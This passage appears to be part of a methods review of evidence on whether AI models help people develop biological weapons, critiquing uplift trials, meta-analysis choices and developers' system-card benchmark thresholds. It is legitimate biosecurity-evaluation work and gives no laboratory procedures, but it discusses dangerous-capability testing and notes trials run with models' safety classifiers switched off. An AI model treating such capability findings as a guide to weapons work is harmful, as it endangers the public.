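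The language-model studies in Peppin and colleagues' table were the classroom exercise, RAND's comparison of attack plans, OpenAI's test with GPT-4, and Anthropic's test of its own model, Claude 3. RAND and OpenAI had found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" but had not fully described its methods. None of the studies included laboratory work, and Peppin and colleagues noted that information alone is not enough for an attack. They concluded that the language models then available to the public did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack compared with the internet.

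There was little direct evidence about misuse of biological AI tools, so the reviewers looked at how well the tools performed in legitimate research. Several studies had found that the structures AlphaFold predicts work less well in drug design than structures measured by experiment. The reviewers saw scarce data as a limit on progress, as the National Academies committee did a few months later. According to the caption of one of their tables, AI tools do not overcome the barriers of skill and resources. The table offers less support for this than it appears to, because they adapted it from the National Academies' 2018 study, which is older than most of the tools in question.

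They found that the research was young, often speculative, and limited in its methods and transparency, and judged that current systems posed no immediate risk. The first finding weakens the second, because immature studies can't establish much either way. They partly acknowledged this, warning that it would be "irresponsible" to read their paper as dismissing the possibility that AI could increase biological risk.

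They recommended studying the whole chain from intention to release instead of testing only models' knowledge, and focusing less on general-purpose models and more on those built or adapted for biology. They also asked for more precise threat models and for tests with clear controls and realistic conditions, and warned against requiring companies to run tests without these qualities. The call for better tests has held up well. The proposed shift in focus is more open to dispute, and four of the 13 authors worked for Cohere or Mistral AI, which develop general-purpose models. Those affiliations don't make the recommendation wrong, but reviewers should note the affiliations of other reviewers as well as trial authors.

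Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) kept the title and verdict in the final version, published in June 2025 in the proceedings of FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They updated a passage on laboratory troubleshooting to mention newer systems, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic said was starting to match or exceed human performance on several biology benchmarks. But they added no studies to their table, where the newest model was still Claude 3. The verdict therefore applies to the systems of 2024, and citing only the 2025 publication date will make it look more current than it is. A search of arXiv found no reply to the paper, though critics may have responded elsewhere.

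### The narrative review of May 2026

The May 2026 reviewer had far more evidence, including wet-lab trials. The reviewer reported finding 20 papers, 11 of them uplift trials, and sorted the trials by users' skill and by setting. Five of the 11 trial entries are for novices, two in a wet lab and three on a computer or on paper. Another three are for people with some experience and three are for experts, all on a computer or on paper. This sorting is the most useful part of the review because it makes it obvious that no wet-lab trial had tested experts, or even people with some experience.

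However, the totals count some studies twice. The 11 entries come from nine studies, because RAND's and OpenAI's each appear under two skill levels. A second table has nine entries on what AI can do alone, and Zhang and colleagues' paper appears in both tables, so the 20 "papers" are 17 sources. Splitting a study by skill level makes sense, but the parts have the same organisers and similar tasks, so a reviewer should not count them as independent studies.

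The reviewer concluded that novices have the most to gain from AI, but that people with training would probably get furthest with it because they ask better questions and notice more of its mistakes. The reviewer judged that AI clearly helps novices with computer-based tasks, gives them at most modest help in the laboratory, and improves attack plans without making them good enough to work. The reviewer also predicted that AI would lift experts to a dangerous level first. This is plausible, but it is an inference, because the laboratory trials that could test it are missing.

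### Ranking the evidence

One way to grade the studies is by the type of evidence they provide. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks evidence in four tiers. The lowest tier contains theoretical arguments, expert interviews and forecasting exercises. The second contains tests of a model's abilities on a computer, including benchmarks, the third contains real-world uplift trials, and the highest contains actual incidents and near misses. SecureBio leaves single demonstrations, such as a transcript of a worrying chatbot conversation, unranked and treats them as a way to communicate evidence.

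SecureBio ranks benchmarks above argument because they are measurements that anyone with access can repeat. Benchmarks cost tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, while a large enough wet-lab trial costs millions. Their scores can be too high if the model saw the answers in training, or too low if evaluators fail to draw out its full ability. SecureBio ranks uplift trials above benchmarks because they measure what people achieve, but it considers only Hong and colleagues' trial large enough so far, and it compares the smallest trials to anecdotes. SecureBio develops benchmarks itself, so it has an interest in people valuing them, though it lists their faults at length.

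The ranking has no clear place for written-plan exercises or for computer-based trials with human participants, such as the one by Zhang and colleagues. These belong between benchmarks and wet-lab trials because they involve users but no physical lab work.

A more serious difficulty is that the value of each type of evidence depends on whether the reviewer wants to show that a risk exists or rule it out.

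| Type of evidence | If the result suggests risk | If the result suggests no risk |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical argument | A reason to gather better evidence | Weak, because the argument may overlook a route to harm |
| Benchmark | Limited, because users may be unable to act on the model's answers | Fairly strong for the knowledge tested, if evaluators drew out the model's full ability |
| Wet-lab uplift trial | Strong for the people and tasks tested | Strong only if the trial was large and close to the threat of concern |
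| Incidents | Strongest, if investigators can show that AI made the difference | Very weak, because there may be no attacks for other reasons |

SecureBio recognises part of this reversal, noting that a model is unlikely to pass knowledge to a novice if it performs badly on a benchmark despite evaluators' best efforts and clearly lacks that knowledge. A cheap test can therefore rule out a particular kind of help more convincingly than an expensive trial with too few participants. A trial may also find no effect because it was too short or recruited the wrong people. SecureBio warns that readers may take such a result to mean "no risk" when the design could not have detected the risk. The top tier has the same problem. Peppin and colleagues noted that nobody was known to have caused real-world harm with a biological AI tool, but that is weak evidence of safety when few people attempt such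 attacks.

A single ranking therefore cannot serve both purposes. The two groups also disagree about who has to prove their case. Peppin and colleagues open their conclusion with Carl Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which puts the burden of proof on people who claim that AI is dangerous. SecureBio argues that wrongly declaring a model safe would do far more harm than wrongly declaring it dangerous, and that society must act on less certainty here than it demands when approving a drug. This is mostly a disagreement about which mistake is worse, and no grading scheme can settle it. A reviewer can at least state how strong the evidence is before judging whether it is strong enough.

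Ranking by type also ignores differences in quality between studies of the same type. Appraising each study separately takes longer but shows why two similar trials deserve different weight. Hong and colleagues registered their outcomes in advance, and their assessors did not know which group each participant was in. They counted the 25 participants who left early or missed too many sessions as failures, so dropouts could not inflate either group's success rate. They also switched off the models' safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous content. RAND's participants used public models that sometimes refused to answer, while OpenAI supplied research versions with fewer safeguards. RAND's result may therefore partly reflect refusals, so it is weaker evidence about what the underlying models could do.

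Reviewers can appraise earlier reviews in the same way. ROBIS, a tool for judging the risk of bias in systematic reviews, covers how a review found and selected its studies as well as what it concluded. A reviewer using ROBIS would mark down both Peppin and colleagues' paper and the May 2026 review for their searches.

### Counting results as votes

Some reviewers sort studies into those with statistically significant results and those without, and go with the majority. This method, called vote counting, fails badly when trials are small. Suppose AI does help, but each trial is so small that it has only a 30 per cent chance of producing a significant result. If a reviewer collects five such trials, there is only a 16 per cent chance that most will be significant. With 15 trials the chance falls to 5 per cent, so gathering more evidence makes the wrong answer more likely.

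When a result is non-significant, the data do not rule out chance, but AI may still have had an effect. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the ratio of completion rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI reducing completion by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Counting this as a vote for "no uplift" discards most of what the trial found.

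Peppin and colleagues came close to vote counting. They wrote in their table's caption that every study with an internet comparison had found a non-significant increase in risk. But the table lists the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear, so the caption reports an unclear result as non-significant. The May 2026 reviewer marked only two of the 11 trial entries as statistically significant, which a vote counter would read as nine to two against uplift. The reviewer did not draw that conclusion, but did infer from two non-significant wet-lab trials that any uplift for novices is too small to be dangerous. That does not follow, especially since the reviewer had noted that both trials were too small to detect an effect reliably.

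A vote can even depend on which participants the reviewer counts. In Hong and colleagues' cell-culture task, more people succeeded with AI than without it. The difference was not significant among all 153 participants (P = 0.059), but it was among the 128 who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions (P = 0.025). The vote therefore changes from "no" to "yes", although the evidence is nearly the same in both analyses.

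### Copying errors

The May 2026 reviewer wrote that no group in Hong and colleagues' trial could complete all the core tasks. But four of 77 people in the AI group completed the core sequence, as did five of 76 in the group with the internet alone. The trial's abstract gives these rates as 5.2 and 6.6 per cent.

The mistake changes the baseline. A reader of the review would think that no novice could do the work, with or without AI, but nine succeeded without an instructor, five of them without AI.

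The same reviewer reported that AI significantly improved performance in cell culture, but didn't mention that this was true only of participants with good attendance. The two literature reviews also differ on the size of RAND's exercise. Peppin and colleagues say it had 45 participants, while the May 2026 reviewer says 36. Both could be correct if they refer to different parts of the exercise, but a reader would have to check RAND's report to find out.

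A reviewer who works alone and summarises results in words can easily make these errors. It is safer for two people to separately copy the number of successes and participants in each group, along with the page and analysis the numbers came from, and then compare their records. A reviewer working alone can still check each sentence about a trial against the trial's abstract, which would have caught the mistake about completion.

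## Combining the results of human trials

After recording each trial's results correctly, a reviewer decides whether to combine them. A meta-analysis merges the results of several studies into one weighted average. It can detect an effect that each study was too small to detect alone, but the average is meaningful only if the studies measured roughly the same thing.

Five trials make up the main early and independent evidence on AI biological uplift. RAND's attack-planning exercise and the GPT-4 trial in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* both date from 2024 and tested models that are now long out of date. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a small pilot that Romero-Severson and colleagues ran in 2025. The other two trials, one by Hong and colleagues and one by Zhang and colleagues, date from 2026.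 AI developers have also run later trials with experts, and those trials need separate checks.

| Trial | Participants | AI | Baseline | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND (2024) | 36 or 45 (reviews differ) | Public chatbots, which sometimes refused | Internet alone | Viability of written attack plans | No statistically significant difference |
| OpenAI (2024) | 100 biology experts and students | GPT-4, with fewer safeguards than the public version | Internet alone | Accuracy of answers about creating a threat | "At most a mild uplift" |
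| Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) | 10 | A language model | Internet alone | Success at physical laboratory work | Too few people for a useful estimate |
| Hong and colleagues (2026) | 153 novices | Mid-2025 models from three developers, without safety classifiers | Internet, with AI blocked | Completion of three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues (2026) | 57 novices | Mid-2025 models, mainly from the same three developers | Internet, without AI search summaries | Accuracy on eight sets of computer-based tasks | Over 17% with AI, about 5% without |

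RAND and OpenAI reported scores on a scale rather than success rates, so their results don't translate directly into a ratio. The 2025 pilot can contribute very little because it had only ten participants. If they were split evenly, one group would have needed at least four more successes than the other for Fisher's exact test to find a significant difference. Only the two 2026 trials report ratios with intervals that a reviewer could easily average.

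### How the choice of test affects significance

OpenAI described the uplift it found as "not large enough to be conclusive". In February 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to press reports that presented this as good news, arguing that a careful analysis of the results gave plenty of reason for concern. Critics also said OpenAI's statistical method understated the effect. A t-test, which compares the average scores of two groups, would reportedly have made the difference statistically significant.

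A strict test can make sense because a team that compares many outcomes will probably find something significant by luck. With ten independent comparisons and no real effect, the chance of at least one significant result is about 40 per cent. Researchers can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence for each comparison, but doing so also makes them more likely to miss a real effect. A strict test is the cautious choice in a drug trial, where it guards against approving a useless treatment, but it may not be in a safety trial, where it can make a dangerous model look harmless.

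Hong and colleagues did not correct their results for individual tasks for multiple comparisons, reasoning that each task reflects a distinct laboratory skill. They also used one-sided tests, which look only for an improvement with AI. They found one significant difference in task success, in cell culture among participants with good attendance (P = 0.025), and its significance depends on both choices. A two-sided test would give a P value of about 0.05, and a standard correction for the four individual tasks tested as secondary outcomes would require one below 0.0125. Both choices are defensible, and the team made them before learning which group each participant was in. But they are another reason not to combine trials by counting how many found a significant effect, since the count would partly reflect each team's choice of test.

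### A difference of one person

In Hong and colleagues' main result, four of 77 participants finished with AI and five of 76 finished without it, a difference of about one person. One more finisher in the AI group would have made the rates almost identical, and two more would have put that group ahead by 7.8 to 6.6 per cent. Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial, notes that one or two lucky participants could swing this result.

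The individual tasks had more successes and therefore provide more information:

| Task | With AI | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The researchers also divided all the tasks except the warm-up into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Active Site's summary gives the figure as 16 of 17 because it counts only the core tasks. These 21 results are not independent evidence of uplift, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so an early lead carries through to later steps.

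To use all this information, Hong and colleagues fitted a hierarchical model, which estimates a separate effect for each task but assumes that the effects are related. The estimate for a task with few successes therefore draws on results from the other tasks and moves towards the average. The model also accounts for differences in participants' skill. It estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. It estimated a ratio of 1.32 for completing all three core tasks, even though the ratio of the raw completion rates was 0.79.

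The raw ratio and the modelled estimate point in opposite directions, so reviewers have to say which one they are quoting. The raw ratio comes from the outcome the team registered in advance, but it depends on only nine successes. The modelled estimate of about 1.4 uses much more of the data, but the team chose this analysis after the trial, and it depends on the assumption that the tasks are related. Hong and colleagues tried three other models and got broadly similar overall estimates, although the results for individual tasks varied. This makes the modelled estimate more credible, but it is still exploratory.

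### What the intervals rule out

The 95% interval for the typical-task estimate runs from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model is right, AI is unlikely to have multiplied novices' success on such a task by more than about 2.6. The interval also includes a doubling, no effect, and a fall of about a quarter. The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helped at least somewhat.

The upper limit applies to novices working for eight weeks with mid-2025 models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, partly because people may get better at using AI and others may build specialised tools on top of the models.

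The trial rules out more when the effect of AI is measured as a difference in completion rates rather than as a ratio. The 95% interval for the difference on the core tasks runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better. Before the results were known, a panel of subject experts and people with strong forecasting records had predicted that 12% of novices would succeed without AI and 27% with it. That gain of 15 points is well outside the interval, but the predicted ratio of 2.25 is inside the interval for relative uplift, which runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The results therefore make a 15-point gain unlikely, but they don't rule out a doubling of the success rate.

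### How many people a trial needs

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will find a significant result if an effect of a given size exists. Hong and colleagues planned for 90 per cent power, expecting 18.8 per cent of participants to succeed without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. On those assumptions, about 75 people per group would have been enough. Far fewer people succeeded than they expected, so the trial had much less power than planned.

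They later calculated that the trial had about 36 per cent power to detect an odds ratio of 2. Odds are the number of successes for each failure, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's. Here, an odds ratio of 2 would mean that the completion rate rose from 6.6 to about 12.3 per cent. Even if AI had helped that much, the trial would probably not have detected it. Its power to detect an odds ratio of 3 was 73 per cent.

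A reviewer can estimate how many people a better trial would need. The usual formula for comparing two success rates, p₁ and p₂, is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of people in each group. The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent in a two-sided test, and 0.84 sets the power at 80 per cent. For a doubling from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, the calculation is:

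n ≈ 7.85 × 0.176 ÷ 0.00436 ≈ 320

The trial would need about 320 people in each group, or 640 in total. With a one-sided test like the one Hong and colleagues used, it would need about 250 per group, which is still more than three times as many as they had. These figures and the pooled estimates below are this reference's own calculations.

Besides recruiting more people, researchers could increase power by using somewhat easier tasks or giving participants more time, so that more of the comparison group succeeds. If 20 per cent of that group succeeded, a trial would need only about 80 people per group to detect a doubling. But an easier task may be less like the work that would stop a real attacker. Measuring progress through each step, as Hong and colleagues did, keeps the difficult task but still collects information from people who don't finish it.

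### Averaging the two 2026 trials

The standard way to average ratios is inverse-variance weighting, which gives more weight to more precise results. The reviewer first takes the natural logarithm of each ratio, so that a doubling and a halving are equally far from no effect. The reviewer then divides the width of the 95% interval on this scale by 3.92 to get the standard error, a measure of uncertainty. Each study's weight is one divided by the square of its standard error.

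| Step | Hong and colleagues, typical task | Zhang and colleagues, overall |
|---|---|---|
| Reported ratio | 1.42 | 4.16 |
| 95% interval | 0.74 to 2.62 | 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Logarithm of the ratio | 0.351 | 1.426 |
| Standard error | 0.323 | 0.245 |
| Weight | 9.6 | 16.7 |

The weighted average of the logarithms is:

(9.6 × 0.351 + 16.7 × 1.426) ÷ (9.6 + 16.7) ≈ 1.03

Converting this back to a ratio gives about 2.8, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 4.1. On its own, this estimate looks like a precise finding that AI nearly triples novices' success.

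The next step is to check whether the studies agree. Heterogeneity is variation between results beyond what chance would produce, and reviewers often measure it with a statistic called I². They first calculate Q by taking each study's distance from the average on the logarithmic scale, squaring it, multiplying it by the study's weight and adding up the results. Here Q is about 7.04. With two studies, chance alone would give a Q of about 1, so:

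I² = (7.04 − 1) ÷ 7.04 ≈ 86%

About 86 per cent of the variation between the results is therefore due to something other than chance. Two studies are too few to estimate this percentage (I²) precisely, but their results are clearly far apart.

Some reviewers would use a random-effects model, which assumes that each study measures a different true effect and estimates the average of those effects. A common version gives an average of about 2.5, with an interval from 0.9 to 7.1. The wider interval better reflects the disagreement between the studies, but the average still combines results from two different kinds of task.

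### Why the average describes neither trial

The pooled figure of 2.8 is above the whole interval for physical tasks and close to the bottom of the interval for computer-based ones, so it is too high for laboratory work and too low for computer-based problems. Zhang and colleagues marked people's answers, while Hong and colleagues tested what people had physically made.

The gap is more likely due to the tasks than to the models, since both trials used models such as OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. In the DNA assembly task, Hong and colleagues found that people with AI made their first request for materials sooner, but asked for the correct materials at about the same rate as people without it. The models often suggested the wrong materials. Even with a correct answer, participants would still have had to carry out the work.

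The two ratios are also on different scales. Zhang and colleagues wrote in their abstract that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but they labelled the interval around that figure as an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, which is closer to a 3.5-fold increase. The other figure, 1.42, is a ratio of success rates. Converting Zhang and colleagues' result to that scale, assuming a baseline of 5 per cent, gives about 3.6, with an interval from 2.4 to 5.3. The pooled figure is still about 2.8, and I² is still above 80 per cent. A reviewer should make this correction, but it doesn't make the studies comparable.

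The weights are misleading too. Zhang and colleagues' trial gets 63 per cent of the weight although it had little more than a third as many participants. One reason is that each participant answered many questions. Ten participants worked through the six question-and-answer sets, which contained 206 questions in total. One person's answers tend to resemble each other, so 40 answers from one person are weaker evidence than single answers from 40 people. A reviewer should check that the interval allows for this before using it. The interval for physical tasks is wide partly because Hong and colleagues' estimate is a prediction for tasks they hadn't tested.

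The trials also assigned participants differently. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned everyone to a group. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned only the 47 participants with scientific backgrounds and programming experience, who did the longer coding and design tasks. The other ten alternated between working with AI and without it. Alternating controls for differences in ability, but what a person learns from AI on one question could help them on a later question without AI, which would make the measured uplift too small.

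The results look much more alike as absolute uplift than as ratios. AI increased cell-culture success by 14 percentage points from a high baseline, and accuracy on the computer-based tasks by about 12 points from a very low one. The ratios are 1.25 and about 3.5, so part of the apparent gap between the trials comes from their baselines. The absolute figures aren't suitable for averaging either, because one measures success in a laboratory and the other measures accuracy on a test.

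### Alternatives to a single average

The simplest alternative is to give a separate estimate for each setting and skill level. For novices working on a computer, a reviewer can report that accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. For novices in a wet lab, the reviewer should give the completion rates of 5.2 and 6.6 per cent, along with the exploratory estimate of 1.42 and its interval. For experts in a wet lab, the reviewer should state that none of these trials provides an estimate. Separate estimates are less convenient than a single number, but each one describes something researchers measured.

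Even within one setting, a reviewer who reports only the overall ratio can hide large differences between tasks and lose evidence about when AI helps. Zhang and colleagues found higher scores with AI on seven of their eight task sets. On a set about handling human pathogens, the average score was 0.41 with AI and 0.10 without it. The exception was a long virology design exercise, on which the group without AI scored slightly higher (0.58 against 0.53), though the difference was not significant. The organisers suspected that giving both groups the key scientific paper had removed much of the advantage of AI, because participants no longer had to find the information. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

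A more ambitious alternative is to extend the hierarchical model from tasks within one trial to several trials. Each trial's results would influence the estimates for trials in the same setting more than those for trials in a different setting. The model could then estimate separate but related effects for physical and computer-based work. But it needs several trials of each kind to estimate how much results usually vary. With only one large wet-lab trial, the reviewer's assumptions would largely determine the result. The model would also work much better with success counts for each task than with a single ratio from each trial, so researchers have a good reason to publish those counts.

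The remaining option is not to pool the results and to explain why, which is the best choice for these five trials. A good review that does this still gives readers the table of results, identifies the differences that make an average misleading, and states what new evidence would change the decision. A second wet-lab trial with similar tasks and a similar baseline would be enough to justify a first attempt at pooling wet-lab results.

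The two 2026 trials are also not fully independent. SecureBio staff co-wrote Zhang and colleagues' paper, and their colleagues helped design and run Hong and colleagues' trial. One of Zhang's co-authors served on the committee that decided which of Hong's participants had attended enough sessions. Any assumption these researchers share could affect both trials, although the overlap is understandable in a small field and is not evidence of bias.

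### When models do better without the user

On most of the task sets for which Zhang and colleagues had comparable results, the best model working alone outscored novices who could use several models. On a test of molecular biology methods, the model scored 0.49 and the novices scored 0.25. On LAB-Bench, a broader test of practical research skills, the scores were 0.61 and 0.42. The assisted novices did better on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, scoring 0.28 compared with 0.21 for the best model alone.

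An uplift trial measures how well people use a model as well as what the model can do. Novices may reject a correct answer or fail to recognise a wrong one. More than 80 per cent of the assisted participants tried to check the models' answers, and about half were unsure which model to believe when they compared answers. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score better. Deferring works on a test where the models are usually right, but in a laboratory, following a confidently stated mistake could waste days.

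Hong and colleagues found similar signs that people were not getting the most out of the models. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. However, people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, so more use would not necessarily have produced better results. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before the trial, but the researchers suggest that effective use may take more skill than this training provided.

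Measured uplift could rise without any new model because people learn to use existing ones better, so a reviewer should record how much training and previous experience participants had. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants had already worked on evaluating language models, so they may have used the models better than a typical novice would.

Novices with AI outscored experts without it on three of the four task sets for which expert scores were available. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes. The comparison shows that novices can get good answers with AI and plenty of time, but not that they would beat experts who had the same amount of time.

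### Lessons from running the wet-lab trial

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a post by a researcher who worked on the wet-lab trial. The researcher considers the trial informative despite its non-significant main result, because it surprised most experts and established how well novices do without AI. That baseline will make it easier to interpret a later trial that finds, for example, a gain of 15 percentage points. The wide interval around the relative effect justifies only a limited change in views about AI, but the low success rate in both groups is a useful finding in itself.

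The post also argues that a large trial is not necessarily more expensive than a benchmark, contrary to a common assumption. The trial cost $1.9 million, while the Virology Capabilities Test cost about $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million, by the author's estimate. The author adds that models often beat new benchmarks within months. Skilled staff were harder to find than money, and the trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work. The author also uses the post to encourage people to apply for jobs at Active Site, so he or she may have an interest in seeing more such trials.

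Trials this long don't fit developers' release schedules, and four new leading models appeared during this one. The METR author proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check benchmark results for models released in between. This would also help reviewers, because trials that repeated the same tasks with the same baseline would be much easier to combine. The author adds that the approach is suitable only when developers can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which rules out models that anyone can download and keep. The author also advises developers to prepare safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, since they can take months to build.

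The author warns against treating trials as conclusive. A trial may underestimate what AI could do outside the study if participants haven't learned to use the models well, or if nobody has yet built useful tools around them. This trial also tested only whether novices could use AI to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. The author wants researchers to start piloting trials with teams of experts, who are harder to recruit. Success is also harder to define when the task is new research, because there is no established result to check the work against.

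## Checking the developers' own evaluations

A developer deciding whether to release a new model relies mostly on its own tests, which it reports in a system card, because large trials take too long to repeat for every model. A reviewer who quotes the card's conclusion without checking it only repeats the developer's opinion. A detailed card lets an outsider check at least part of the reasoning.

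### How to audit a system card

An auditor lists every biological test in the system card, works out what each one measures, compares each result with the developer's threshold, and checks whether the developer's conclusion follows. A dated copy of the card is useful because developers edit cards after publishing them. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, and two days later added a credit for an outside group's work on one of the biology tests.

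Luca Righetti, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, published an early audit of this kind, *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (2024). (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) OpenAI had said that its model o1-preview could help experts plan an attack but could not meaningfully help novices, because they would need hands-on laboratory skills. OpenAI was still developing a laboratory test of this claim when it released the model, and relied on three multiple-choice tests instead. Righetti reasoned that these tests supported the claim only if they were clearly easier than helping a novice in a laboratory and the model clearly failed them.

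| Test | o1-preview | Experts | Clearly easier than helping a novice? | Did the model clearly fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in laboratory protocols) | 81% | About 79%, with internet access | Yes | No |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 69% | Not reported | Possibly, but OpenAI published no sample questions | Impossible to tell |
| Cloning Scenarios (predicting the results of DNA experiments) | 39% | 60% | No | It scored below experts, but lacked the software they used |

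None of the tests met both conditions. o1-preview fell well short of experts only on Cloning Scenarios, a test built to see whether AI could help professional researchers, so a model could do badly on it and still be useful to a novice. Righetti also suspected that o1-preview would have done better with specialised software, but when the US AI Safety Institute gave it such tools, its score did not clearly improve.

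Righetti concluded that he couldn't tell whether o1-preview was dangerous, and that OpenAI might not be able to tell either. He could check the claim only because OpenAI had published more than most developers. He disclosed that his employer had funded two of the three tests.

### Epoch AI's audit of eight developers

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, conducted a broader audit in June 2025. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025) examined what eight developers had published about their latest models to see whether the developers' tests gave strong evidence that language models could help amateurs develop biological weapons.

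| Developer and model | Biological tests | Benchmarks among them | Threshold for each test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 10 | 4 (40%) | For many tests |
| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini | 4 | 2 (50%) | No |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 4 (80%) | No |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Mentioned, with almost no detail | Unknown | No |
| xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek | None published | None published | No |

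The percentages depend on how the auditor counts the tests. Ho and Berg treated four parts of LAB-Bench, the test of practical research skills, as one benchmark. If they had counted the parts separately, benchmarks would have made up 7 of Anthropic's 13 tests, or 54 per cent. For a developer with only four or five tests, adding or dropping one benchmark also changes the percentage a lot. The more useful finding is that all three developers relied heavily on benchmarks, while only Anthropic reported an uplift trial of its current model.

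Outsiders could not tell whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had tested their models privately. xAI wrote in a draft policy that it had "examined utilizing" four biological tests, but it did not say publicly whether it had used them. A reviewer should record these models as unassessed rather than as low-scoring.

Comparing developers is hard even when they publish their results. Each uses some private tests, so outsiders rarely learn how one company's model would perform on another's tests. Ho and Berg noted that o4-mini was broadly as capable as Claude Opus 4, yet nobody knew how it would do in Anthropic's uplift trial. Independent bodies can test several companies' models in the same way, but they had not done so often, and two of the published comparisons did not name the models.

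### Which benchmarks are most informative

The three benchmarks developers used most were the Virology Capabilities Test, LAB-Bench and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Ho and Berg judged the virology test substantially more informative than the other two. Its questions often include images, and many depend on tacit knowledge that people can't find with a search engine.

LAB-Bench covers biology in general and draws on published information. Its developers wrote the ProtocolQA questions by taking public protocols and inserting mistakes for the model to find. Ho and Berg doubted that these resemble the mistakes people make in a laboratory, and pointed out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. They compared many WMDP questions to a science quiz. WMDP's developers designed it partly to help researchers remove hazardous knowledge from models, so they had less reason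 to make its questions resemble laboratory work.

Tests of apparently similar skills can produce different results. In a reply to Righetti's post, the developer of BioLP-bench, another protocol benchmark, compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o. The models had similar scores on ProtocolQA, 48 and 53 per cent respectively, but on BioLP-bench Claude scored only 7 per cent and GPT-4o scored 17. A developer that reported just one of these tests would mislead readers about how far apart the models were.

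### Saturation and test formats

Ho and Berg found that LAB-Bench and WMDP were largely saturated. In early 2023, models mostly scored below human experts on public biology benchmarks, but by mid-2025 they had overtaken the experts on most of them and were approaching full marks. The virology test was the exception, so Ho and Berg overstated their finding when they wrote in their discussion that the public benchmarks were "essentially entirely saturated".

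In its Claude 4 system card, Anthropic called the virology test saturated because the model had passed the expert average of 22.1 per cent. Ho and Berg thought this was a mistake, since the best score at the time was only 43.8 per cent. Later results support them. In April 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported a score of 57.4 per cent, up from 48.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, so the test could still distinguish between models.

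A test's format affects when it saturates. OpenAI asked o3 and its predecessor o1 to choose one correct answer to each question on the virology test, and reported that both scored 59 per cent, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, which helped develop the test, recommends asking for every correct answer. In that harder format, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, used this case to show why a developer should say when it has changed a test. The experts' score of 22.1 per cent also comes from the harder format, so comparing it with 59 per cent would greatly exaggerate the models' lead.

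A saturated test can no longer support a claim of safety, but it doesn't establish danger either. In a post for the blog Planned Obsolescence, Righetti wrote that developers take a model's failure on a test as reassurance, but when a later model passes, people object that the test was too easy and the developer writes a harder one. He warned that models could pass every available test while decision-makers still thought the evidence too weak to justify burdensome measures. He therefore wanted developers to agree in advance on a test whose result would justify such measures.

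### A threshold of 125 per cent

Anthropic's uplift trial for Claude Opus 4 shows why an auditor should do the arithmetic. Participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and assessors scored them. According to Ho and Berg, the internet-only baseline was 25 per cent, and Anthropic set the threshold for "significant additional risk" at five times the baseline. The score needed to reach it was therefore:

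25% × 5 = 125%

If scores could not exceed 100 per cent, the largest possible relative uplift was fourfold, so no result could have reached the fivefold threshold. On such a scale, a fivefold uplift is possible only if the baseline is 20 per cent or lower. The threshold could still make sense if scores could go above 100 per cent, but Anthropic did not publish the range of scores or the marking scheme.

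Anthropic also gave a "raw uplift" of 0.8 without making its relation to the fivefold figure clear. Ho and Berg suggested that it might be the gain divided by the score with AI. If *a* is the score with AI and *c* is the score without it, then:

(a − c) ÷ a = 1 − c/a = 1 − 1/5 = 0.8

The two figures are therefore consistent with each other, but both require a score of 125 per cent. Staying below a threshold that no model can reach is not evidence of safety. In AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman called this threshold and the one for another Anthropic biology test "absurd". Anthropic was open to this criticism partly because it had published a threshold. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gave none for individual tests, so reviewers had nothing comparable to check.

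### Weak evidence and a justified precaution

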